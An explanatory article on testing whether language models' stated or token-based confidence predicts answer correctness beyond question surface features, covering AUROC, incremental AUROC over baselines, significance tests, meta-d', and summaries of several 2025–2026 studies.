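# Testing Whether a Model's Confidence Predicts Its Correctness Beyond the Surface Features of the Question

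## What is being tested: confidence, correctness and surface features

A language model's confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Sometimes the model writes the estimate out ("90% sure"), and sometimes a researcher computes it from the model's internal numbers or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. Right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Showing that models have some knowledge of what they know takes a further test, because the question alone is often enough to predict how well a model will do.

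Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and correctly answers Canberra with 95% confidence. It is then asked a 150-word question about the tax treatment of a partnership's loss when one partner has lent the firm money and leaves halfway through the year. It answers wrongly, with 40% confidence. Its confidence was higher on the right answer, as it should be. But someone who had never used the model and couldn't solve the tax problem would also have guessed, from the length and subject of the questions, that the first answer was right and the second wrong. The results fit a model with some access to the state of its own knowledge, but they fit equally well a model that has learned to give high numbers for short trivia and low numbers for long legal problems.

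### Correctness, one answer at a time

Confidence has to predict item-level correctness, meaning whether the model's answer to a particular question is right. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question, its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help users tell which answers to distrust.

Even answers to trivia questions are hard to grade correctly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set. It corrects seven grades where a right answer had been marked wrong, and drops a question on the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes answer keys that list only "physics"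 as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other true answers count as errors. Such faults are concentrated in particular topics, so a system can score well at predicting errors by learning which topics have bad keys.

Correctness, which confidence should predict, is also a property of a single attempt, whereas difficulty is a property of the question (*Confidence Comes from Experience*, 2026). A model that picks its words with some randomness can get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

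### Where the confidence number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence is what the model reports in words, as a percentage, a yes or no, or a phrase from a list. The request can come before or after the model answers. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, ask beforehand, "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" and take a yes or a no. In the prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees the question again with its earlier answer and picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Wording may matter too, so *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* asks about each fixed answer again in two other ways. In one, the model gives the probability that its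 answer is wrong, and the researchers subtract that from one.

Seo and colleagues prefer to predict errors before the model answers, because a predictor that can read the answer may just judge it as a piece of text, which is closer to reading comprehension than to self-knowledge. However, a prediction made beforehand cannot account for a slip the model makes during that particular attempt.

Token confidence is calculated from a model's output probabilities, without asking the model how confident it is. Models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Seo and colleagues average the few highest probabilities at the first token of the answer; other versions use the whole answer. Moran and Whiting point out two obstacles. Some companies do not release the full probabilities, and when a model reasons in writing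 first, the reasoning has largely settled the final answer before the model assigns probabilities to it.

Agreement among repeated answers can be measured without access to the model's internals. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* has the model answer the same question three more times and takes the fraction that match the original answer. This score is coarse, since three repeats allow only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model that repeats the same falsehood every time also scores 1.

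The last method uses the hidden state, the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Seo and colleagues use a three-layer neural network. Training a probe requires questions on which the model's answers have already been graded, which gives it an advantage over simply asking the model for a confidence number. But the hidden state encodes the question as well as whatever the model has retrieved, so a probe can learn that answers to history questions are probably wrong without using anything that could be called self-knowledge.

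### Three things that confidence may track

Surface features are properties of a question's text that anyone can identify without knowing anything about the model, such as length, topic or question type. Seo and colleagues describe how topic and type work as shortcuts for predicting correctness. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor of its correctness can do well by recognising history questions. If some questions offer two choices and others are open-ended, blind guessing gets about half of the two-choice questions right and almost none of the open-ended ones, so a predictor can separate likely successes from likely failures by format alone.

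Some tests of self-knowledge measure only how well a model reads the question. Seo and colleagues make this criticism of SelfAware, an earlier data set in which a model has to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whether a small model, a large model or a person is answering. Since the right response never depends on the model, a perfect score requires only careful reading.

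Shared difficulty is the part of a question's difficulty that is common to many models. Two eight-word geography questions can look alike but differ greatly in how many models get them right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* measures shared difficulty as the fraction of three other models that solved the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses the error rate across a larger population of models and finds that it agrees only moderately with human difficulty labels, with rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of competition mathematics problems (1 would be perfect agreement). Human labels are therefore a poor substitute for other models' results.

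Model-specific self-knowledge is information about a model's own chance of being right that is not available from the question text or other models' results. Moran and Whiting use a stricter notion, individuated metacognition, which also requires the model to make the judgment without using the ability it is judging. On their definition, a model that solves a maths problem in its reasoning and then reports that it can solve it has shown only that it can do maths. How strict to be depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer may accept a confidence that came from working the problem twice.

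A single question can pull the three apart. Take "Where was Albert Einstein's mother born?" It is short, the name could hardly be better known, and the subject is biography, so the surface features all point to an easy question. The answer is Cannstatt, now part of Stuttgart. Suppose that eight models out of ten get it wrong, most of them with Ulm, where Einstein himself was born. Confidence that follows surface features will be high, and confidence that follows shared difficulty will be low. Now compare one of the two models that answer correctly with one of the eight that do not. Both have read the same text, and the record of the other models is nearly the same for both. If the first reports 90% and the second 20%, something about the models themselves has probably got into the numbers. (One question cannot establish it, since the first model may report 90% on everything.)

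The Einstein case is invented, but *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports the same confusion in real models. The stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed the fame of the person or thing in the question more closely than whether the model knew the fact. Fame is a borderline case in this scheme. An outsider can look it up without any knowledge of the model, so it belongs with the surface features if the researcher includes it. If not, its effect will show up later as shared difficulty or, worse, be mistaken for self-knowledge.

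### AUROC and calibration

The usual score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Question | Length in words | Confidence | Answer |
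|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 95% | right |
| B | 11 | 90% | right |
| C | 14 | 70% | wrong |
| D | 60 | 40% | right |
| E | 85 | 30% | wrong |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A and B both have higher confidence than C and E. D has higher confidence than E (40 against 30) but lower confidence than C (40 against 70). The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

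Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures whether confidence matches the rate of correct answers, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every confidence in the table were halved, AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order would not change, but the confidences would look far too low. If the model instead gave all five answers 60% confidence, its calibration on this set would be perfect, since three of the five are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied.

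The literature uses "calibration" inconsistently. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) use "metacognitive sensitivity" for the ability to separate right from wrong answers and "calibration" for the match between confidence and actual rates of correctness. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. This ranking matters most for the question of self-knowledge, because anyone with a batch of graded answers can rescale confidence scores that are too high or too low, but no rescaling that keeps their order can fix a bad ranking.

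Ranking the same five answers by length, shortest first, gives the same order as ranking them by confidence (A, B, C, D, E), so the AUROC is again 5/6, or about 0.83. Word count alone therefore produces a result that would look respectable in a paper.

### Why it matters where the signal comes from

Confidence is useful when someone acts on it, for example when a model or the system around it abstains (declines to answer) because confidence is low. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that should answer "I don't know" and pass the patient to a clinician when a question falls outside its scope. Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rest are partial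 answers and refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026, so when the model didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer where it could have declined.

That rate describes a model's behavior but gives little evidence of what information its confidence contains. A model could lower the rate by declining questions at random, but it would lose correct answers as well as wrong ones. To decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, it needs a signal that distinguishes between them.

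A signal based only on surface features might work quite well on a steady stream of familiar questions, and an operator who only wants fewer wrong answers has little reason to care where the signal comes from. There is less reason to use a large model to produce it, since the text encoder that Seo and colleagues use to read surface features has 22.7 million parameters, roughly 1/350 as many as LLaMA-3-8B. The more serious problem is that the signal can stop working when the questions change. A rule such as "long legal questions are risky" holds for the mix of questions that produced it. At a law firm where every question is long and legal, the rule would mark them all as risky and no longer separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. This is Seo and colleagues' main practical objection to error predictors that rely on such shortcuts.

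Confidence that reflects only shared difficulty is good enough for many decisions to abstain, but choosing between models item by item requires model-specific self-knowledge. A router sends each question to whichever of several models is most likely to get it right, and Moran and Whiting note that routing by confidence presumes that a model's stated confidence is informative about its own ability on the item at hand. If two models both lose confidence on the same hard questions, a router can use their confidence to identify those questions, and perhaps to send them to a person, but not to decide which of the two models to use.

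### The basic test

The test starts with a surface-feature baseline, a classifier trained on some of a model's graded answers to predict correctness from surface features alone. The features can be a handwritten list (word count, topic, format) or the output of a small text encoder, which may catch shortcuts missing from such a list. The baseline's AUROC is measured on questions it has not seen. The classifier is then retrained with the model's confidence as an additional input, and the rise in AUROC on the unseen questions is the AUROC increment. In the five-answer table the increment is zero, because confidence ranks the answers in the same order as length does. An increment clearly above zero would mean that confidence carries information the baseline's features miss. That information could still be shared difficulty, and to rule this out the baseline must also include other models' results.

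## What an AUROC comparison can and cannot show

In the five-answer table, length and confidence had the same AUROC. Five answers are too few to show where a score comes from, so the next two invented examples are larger. Both use the same 200 questions, 100 easy and 100 hard, and anyone can tell which are which from the text. The model gets 90 of the easy questions right and 30 of the hard ones.

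### Confidence that only follows difficulty

In the first example, the model's confidence is 0.9 on every easy question and 0.4 on every hard one. It gets 120 questions right and 80 wrong, which makes 9,600 pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Higher confidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | hard | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | right answer | 6,300 |
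| easy | easy | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| hard | hard | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tie | 1,050 |
| hard | easy | 30 × 10 = 300 | wrong answer | 0 |

The AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.8125. The confidence is also fairly well calibrated, since 0.9 matches the accuracy on easy questions and 0.4 is only a little high for the hard ones. But within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.5. A classifier that uses only the group (easy or hard) ranks the answers exactly as the confidence does, so it also scores 0.8125. Adding the confidence as a second input leaves that ranking unchanged.

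The score is above 0.5 only because of pairs of one easy and one hard question, and the number of those pairs depends on the mix of questions the test's designers chose. The same model reporting the same confidences would score 0.73 if the test had 300 hard questions instead of 100, and 0.5 if it had only hard questions.

### Confidence that scores lower and adds information

In the second example the questions and answers stay the same, but the model now reports only "high" or "low" confidence. In both groups it reports "high" on 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

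| Group and confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy, high | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| easy, low | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| hard, high | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| hard, low | 9 | 49 | 16% |

The AUROC of confidence alone is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The right answer has "high" and the wrong one "low" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, well below the 0.8125 of the classifier that uses only the group.

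A classifier that combines group membership and confidence ranks the answers in the order of the table's rows. This doesn't change the 6,300 pairs that group membership ordered correctly or the 300 it ordered wrongly. It changes only the 3,000 pairs in which both answers come from the same group. The group-only classifier ties those pairs, so they get half credit, or 1,500. Confidence orders them with an AUROC of 0.70, which raises their credit to 2,100. The total is then 8,400 of 9,600, or 0.875, so the AUROC increment is 0.0625.

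### Three different questions

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Which predictor scores higher alone? | equal, 0.8125 each | baseline, 0.8125 against 0.70 |
| What does confidence add to the baseline? | 0 | 0.0625 |
| What is the AUROC of confidence within groups of equal difficulty? | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Only the second model's confidence contains information that the question's text does not, but someone who saw only the AUROC of confidence would prefer the first model, 0.8125 to 0.70. The head-to-head comparison in the top row suits an operator who can use only one signal and wants the better one, but it can't show whether confidence carries extra information.

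Medical statisticians have long studied this problem, because a new blood marker has to improve on predictions from age, sex and the other things a doctor already knows. Janes, Longton and Pepe, in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, distinguish a marker's accuracy after adjusting for background variables from the accuracy it adds to them. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that if either quantity is zero, so is the other. For confidence, the added accuracy is zero exactly when confidence is unrelated to correctness among questions with identical baseline features. The proof uses the fact that no ranking can have a larger area under the curve than a ranking by the true probability of being right, given all the inputs. If adding confidence leaves the area unchanged, it must also have left those probabilities unchanged.

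The theorem concerns true probabilities, which a classifier fitted to a few thousand graded answers only approximates. Much of the difficulty below comes from that approximation error. Also, even when the within-group AUROC is at chance in exactly the cases where confidence adds nothing to the overall AUROC, the two effects differ in size. In the second example, confidence has an AUROC 0.20 above chance within each group but adds 0.0625 to the overall AUROC.

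### Why AUROCs do not add up

AUROCs cannot be added or subtracted as if they were amounts of information. Two useless predictors each score 0.5, and those scores add up to 1, the score of a perfect predictor. Measuring from chance level, 0.5, does not fix the problem. In the second example, confidence is 0.20 above chance and the baseline is 0.3125 above chance. These add up to 0.5125, but a perfect predictor is only 0.5 above chance. The combined predictor is 0.375 above chance.

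The AUROC of confidence minus that of the baseline is 0 in the first example, where confidence adds no information, and −0.1125 in the second, where it does. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much information confidence adds. The same caution applies to the subtraction in Seo and colleagues' Approximate Question-side Effect, which belongs with the hidden-state probes.

An increment is also a difference between two AUROCs, but here one classifier uses all the inputs of the other plus confidence. The sign of the increment is therefore meaningful, but its size depends heavily on how good the baseline already was. Throughout the table below, confidence is "high" on 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers in each group, while the gap between the groups grows.

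| Accuracy, easy / hard | Baseline | Baseline with confidence | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 90% / 30% | 0.8125 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.019 |

Confidence can help only with pairs that the baseline does not rank, which are all pairs in the top row, 31% in the middle row and 9.5% in the bottom row. In every row, the odds of a right answer within a group are 5.4 times as high when confidence is "high" as when it is "low". The same signal can therefore add 0.02 to the AUROC of a strong baseline and 0.20 to that of a weak one. Increments are comparable only over the same baseline and the same questions. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a clearly significant marker may barely change the AUROC of a good existing model.

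A small increase in AUROC can still matter to people who use the score. Pepe and colleagues analyse 426 patients who had surgical tests for a narrowed kidney artery. Adding a blood measurement to the clinical variables raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. At a threshold that caught 80% of patients with the disease, the share of patients without it who would be sent for the risky surgical test fell from 44% to 31%.

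### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is too weak, the model gets credit for information that is obvious from the question's text. Suppose the easy and hard questions in the first example have the same length, and the researcher's baseline uses only length. The baseline scores 0.5, and the increment is 0.3125, all of which comes from differences in difficulty that a reader could easily have seen.

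A baseline that includes the right features in the wrong form causes the same problem. A model might do well on very short questions and on very long ones that contain their own answer, but badly on those in between. If the baseline includes only a linear term for length, it captures little of this pattern, and confidence that follows the pattern will seem to add information even though it reflects only length. Pepe and colleagues note more generally that a test of an added predictor is valid only if the regression without it has roughly the correct form.

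Adding features does not guarantee a strong baseline either. A classifier with hundreds of inputs and only a few hundred graded answers will partly fit noise, and so do worse on new questions than the best classifier using the same inputs. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulate this with a regression on 15 medical markers. When trained on small samples, the regression falls short of its theoretical AUROC on new cases, and the shortfall shrinks as the training set grows. A text encoder trained on too few answers can miss surface signal in the same way, and the confidence score then captures that signal instead.

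A baseline can also include too much. For example, a researcher might include the fame of the person a question is about, measured by page views. Famous people appear more often in training text, so a model is more likely to know facts about them. A model could give high confidence because it recognises a famous name, which would mislead it on a question about Einstein's mother. It could also give high confidence because it retrieves the fact easily, as it does more often for famous people. Page views predict both kinds of confidence, so a baseline that includes them accounts for the first kind, as it should, but also for much of the second.

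If adding confidence to such a baseline doesn't increase AUROC, confidence is redundant for a user who already has page views. Redundant information does not count as model-specific self-knowledge under the definition used here. However, the comparison doesn't show how the model arrived at its confidence. Testing whether the model uses information about its own state at all would require other evidence, such as an experiment that changes that state while keeping the question the same.

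No single baseline suits every purpose, so it is better to use several in sequence. The first includes only length and format. Later ones add topic, then a text encoder, then fame, measured by page views, and then other models' results. The researcher reports how much adding confidence raises AUROC over each baseline. If that gain drops from 0.10 to 0.02 once fame is included, page views also provide most of the information that confidence had added.

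### Testing whether the increment is real

The standard test fits two logistic regressions, which predict the odds of a right answer from a weighted sum of inputs. One uses only the baseline features, and the other also uses confidence. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If confidence adds nothing, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. In the first example it is exactly 0, because confidence just relabels the group. In the second it is 19.9, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 samples. The closely related Wald test divides the weight on confidence by its standard error.

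Many researchers instead compare the two AUROCs directly with DeLong's test, which divides their difference by an estimate of its standard error. The test performs badly when one classifier includes all the other's predictors and both are fitted and tested on the same data. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated 2,000 data sets of 500 cases for each of many settings. When the added marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, while DeLong's test did so at most 0.6% of the time. DeLong's test was so conservative that it also missed many real improvements. For one useful marker, it detected the improvement 58% of the time over a useless baseline and 36% over a moderately good one, while the likelihood-ratio test detected it about 91% of the time over either.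 Pepe and colleagues tried to correct the comparison by refitting both regressions in every bootstrap sample (a data set redrawn at random from the original), but the false-alarm rate was still only 1.2% to 1.4%.

Chen and colleagues replied that the test had been misused. DeLong's method compares two fixed classifiers on data that neither has seen, and in simulations of that situation its false-alarm rate was close to 5%. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, likewise attribute the problem to developing and testing a model on the same data set. The likelihood-ratio test can give too many false alarms in small samples. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with 16 markers, its false-alarm rate was 10% with 60 cases of one kind and 30 of the other, and 5.5% with 480 of each.

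For language models, the choice of test depends mostly on the baseline. If the baseline uses only a few features and the data include many errors, the likelihood-ratio test is simple and powerful. With a text encoder, the test is hard to justify because the encoder has far too many parameters for the test's assumptions. The researcher instead trains both classifiers on one set of questions, freezes them and compares them on another. This answers the slightly different question of whether these two trained classifiers differ, and a larger training set could change the answer. For nested regressions, *A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference for Incremental Gain* (Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki, 2020) describes another test, which shuffles the data and has error rates and power close to those of the likelihood-ratio test.

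With tens of thousands of questions, even a gain too small to matter will be statistically significant. Pepe and colleagues therefore prioritize estimating the gain over testing its significance, and suggest that anyone who does run a test should test whether the gain exceeds the smallest improvement worth having.

### Holding the baseline fixed

The third question, about groups of equal difficulty, can be answered with the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe (2009) define in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* as a weighted average of the curves within each group. For confidence, the area under this curve is the average, over all right answers, of the share of wrong answers in the same group that have lower confidence. The area is correctly 0.5 in the first example and 0.70 in the second.

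When groups differ in accuracy, the choice of weights can affect the result. Averaging over right answers gives the easy group three quarters of the weight (90 of 120), although it has only 10 wrong answers to compare with those 90. Averaging over wrong answers would give it one eighth. Both averages are 0.70 here because the AUROC is 0.70 within each group, but on real data they could differ substantially.

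Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021 to study what language models' internal vectors encode, uses prediction error instead of rank. It trains one probe on the baseline and another on both the baseline and the new signal, then compares their log loss, the average surprise at the true outcome in bits. In the second example, the uncertainty starts at 0.971 bits per question. Knowing the group removes 0.296 bits, leaving 0.675, and adding confidence removes another 0.072, leaving 0.603. Confidence alone would remove 0.114 bits, but part of that overlaps with the group's contribution, so the stand-alone amounts do not add up here either.

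### Repeated questions and rare errors

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times, with different prompts or random settings. All copies of a question must then go together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the baseline can memorise which questions the model fails, which raises its test score for reasons unrelated to surface features. The bootstrap should also resample whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

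A study can have many answers but too few errors to estimate an AUROC precisely. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short case descriptions, mostly pointing to either Alzheimer-type decline or depression, and gave each to GPT-4.1-nano in three prompt formats. On the 108 trials that had a correct diagnosis, the model made 7 errors, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876. AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, so each error is in one seventh of the pairs, and moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.14. The seven errors also came from at most six case descriptions, all of them moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting or missing information. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same test, so its AUROC is undefined.

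Nazzal also fitted a regression that adjusted for strength of evidence, missing or conflicting information, and prompt format, with standard errors that allow for the repeated cases. After adjustment, confidence was about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. But the adjustment treats evidence for the two diagnoses alike, and the model was right on every moderate depression case, so some of the 5 points may reflect difficulty that the adjustment misses.

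### Type-2 AUROC and meta-d'

Psychologists have encountered the same problem in people. They call the task itself type 1 and the judgment of one's own answer type 2, so they call the AUROC of confidence against correctness the type-2 AUROC. They also have a theory of how high it should be.

Signal detection theory describes a two-choice task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each review gives the observer a single number as internal evidence. The numbers for negative reviews follow one bell curve and those for positive reviews follow another. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between their centres is called d' ("d-prime"). The observer answers according to which side of a cutoff the number falls on, and an ideal observer bases its confidence on the number's distance from that cutoff.

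When d' is large, errors are rare and those that occur lie close to the cutoff, where confidence is low. Type-2 AUROC therefore rises with d' even in an observer that uses all of its evidence. With the cutoff in the middle, accuracy is p = Φ(d'/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and the ideal observer's type-2 AUROC is

(Φ(d'/√2) − p²) / (2p(1 − p)).

| d' | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC of an ideal observer |
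|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers monitor themselves perfectly. Ranking them by AUROC would only rank their accuracy.

Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer and below 1 when some of that evidence is lost.

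*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", with 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each combination of model and task. Type-2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on sentiment. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

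The correction adjusts for average accuracy, so it doesn't account for a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model takes a two-choice test and gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 55 of 100 hard ones, with errors split evenly between the two options. It reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one. Overall accuracy is 75%, which gives a d' of 1.35. The model reports high confidence on 63% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, and an ideal observer would need a d' of 2.45 to match that. The M-ratio is therefore 1.8, nominally far better than the ideal observer's 1, although confidence within each group doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ratio is inflated because confidence tracks the difference between easy and hard questions, which a single d' ignores. Wang, Wu and colleagues also assume one d' per task in *Decoupling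 Metacognition from Cognition*, where they fit a related model to two-choice questions. Such methods can stop an easy data set from inflating a model's score, but they don't correct for variation in difficulty within the data set.

A more basic problem is that open-ended questions have no pair of options from which to calculate d'. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, instead calculate both d' and meta-d' from the correctness of answers and the model's confidence in them. They report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 for six models on a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that when both numbers come from the same table of confidence and correctness, their ratio no longer measures how much of the evidence the confidence ratings use. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper made the same mistake.

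### Four models and 224,000 trials

Cacioli put 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question at seven temperatures, settings that control how randomly it picks its words, which makes 224,000 trials. Confidence was token confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In place of meta-d' the study uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all. These are the TriviaQA results at temperature 1:

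| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.847 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.760 | 0.151 |

If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, accuracy rises by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base and by 17 for Gemma. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was in three of the four models.

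Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. That relation came largely from grading errors. The automatic scorer often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and so missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence went from the most informative to the third most informative. The rank correlation weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. A human check found that about 18% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejects are right, so small differences between the models are not very reliable. The errors also meant that length, a surface feature of the answer, affected the grades, and no baseline built on the question would detect that effect.

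The headline numbers are weak evidence of self-knowledge. In the first invented example, where confidence reflects only the difficulty group, the AUROC is 0.81 and the share of uncertainty removed is 0.30, a share as high as the best of these four models achieves. The breakdown by topic is more useful. Within each of six TriviaQA topics, every model's confidence still removed some of the uncertainty, from 0.08 for Gemma on science and technology to 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sports. A model that was only more confident on its strong topics than on its weak ones would have scored near zero within each topic. These broad topics therefore cannot explain the whole signal, though question length, wording and the fame of the people mentioned still could.

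## Stated confidence against a classifier that reads the text

Giving the same question to a simple classifier and comparing its predictions with the model's confidence is a direct way to find out how much of that confidence could come from the question's wording. Moran and Whiting did this in May 2026 as part of a larger study of 20 models. Their question-only classifier clearly beat the model's own confidence on one of six benchmarks, roughly tied with it on two and scored lower on three. The classifier did better in the result they emphasize, but there it also used what the model wrote while deciding how confident to be.

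### The design

The 20 models include Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models. Moran and Whiting withheld some helpful material for five of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,000 | facts from Wikipedia | the passage containing the answer |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | exam questions in 14 subjects | the answer options |
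| LegalBench | 1,000 | whether a contract excerpt contains a given type of clause | nothing |
| MATH | 500 | competition problems | the worked solution |
| OmniMath | 1,000 | olympiad problems | the worked solution |
| SciCode | 421 | scientific functions to write in Python | background facts and formulas |

Before each attempt at a question, Moran and Whiting asked the model whether it could answer correctly without extra help. The model wrote a brief explanation and then a yes or a no. For most of the study, each model gave one such judgment per question. For the classifier test, Moran and Whiting chose one model per benchmark (two on SQuAD) whose accuracy and share of yes answers were near the median, and asked each for this judgment 20 times per question at temperature 1. They used the share of yes answers among the 20 as the model's confidence.

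The classifier is a ridge logistic regression, a version that penalizes large weights so that it fits less noise. It uses these features:

| | Question (19 features) | Model's reasoning about its confidence (21 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | characters, words, sentences, average word length | characters, words, sentences, average sentence length |
| Variety | share of distinct words | shares of distinct two-word and three-word sequences |
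| Wording | any negation; number of constraints such as "must" | hedges, sentences with hedges, certainty words, causal connectives, negations, first-person pronouns |
| Notation | any mathematics; any code | digits, arithmetic operators |
| Other | reading grade level; number of answer-choice markers; eight question types such as "what", "why" and "compute" | self-corrections, insight words, difficulty words, phrases such as "not sure", 25 words that tend to accompany errors (such as "stuck"), step markers, question marks |

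Moran and Whiting fitted a separate regression for each pair of model and benchmark. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all data from the same question in one fold.

The question features are weak by design. None of them records whether a question is about history or physics, or how famous the person in it is.

### What the question text predicts

These are the AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Model | Model's confidence | Question only | Question and reasoning | Question and answer attempt |
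|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

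Moran and Whiting give no error bars. An AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02 on 1,000 questions if the model gets half of them right, and about 0.03 on SciCode's 421. Given errors of that size, the question-only classifier ties with stated confidence on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and its lower AUROC on SciCode could be due to chance. The gaps on LegalBench, OmniMath and SQuAD are probably too large to be due to chance.

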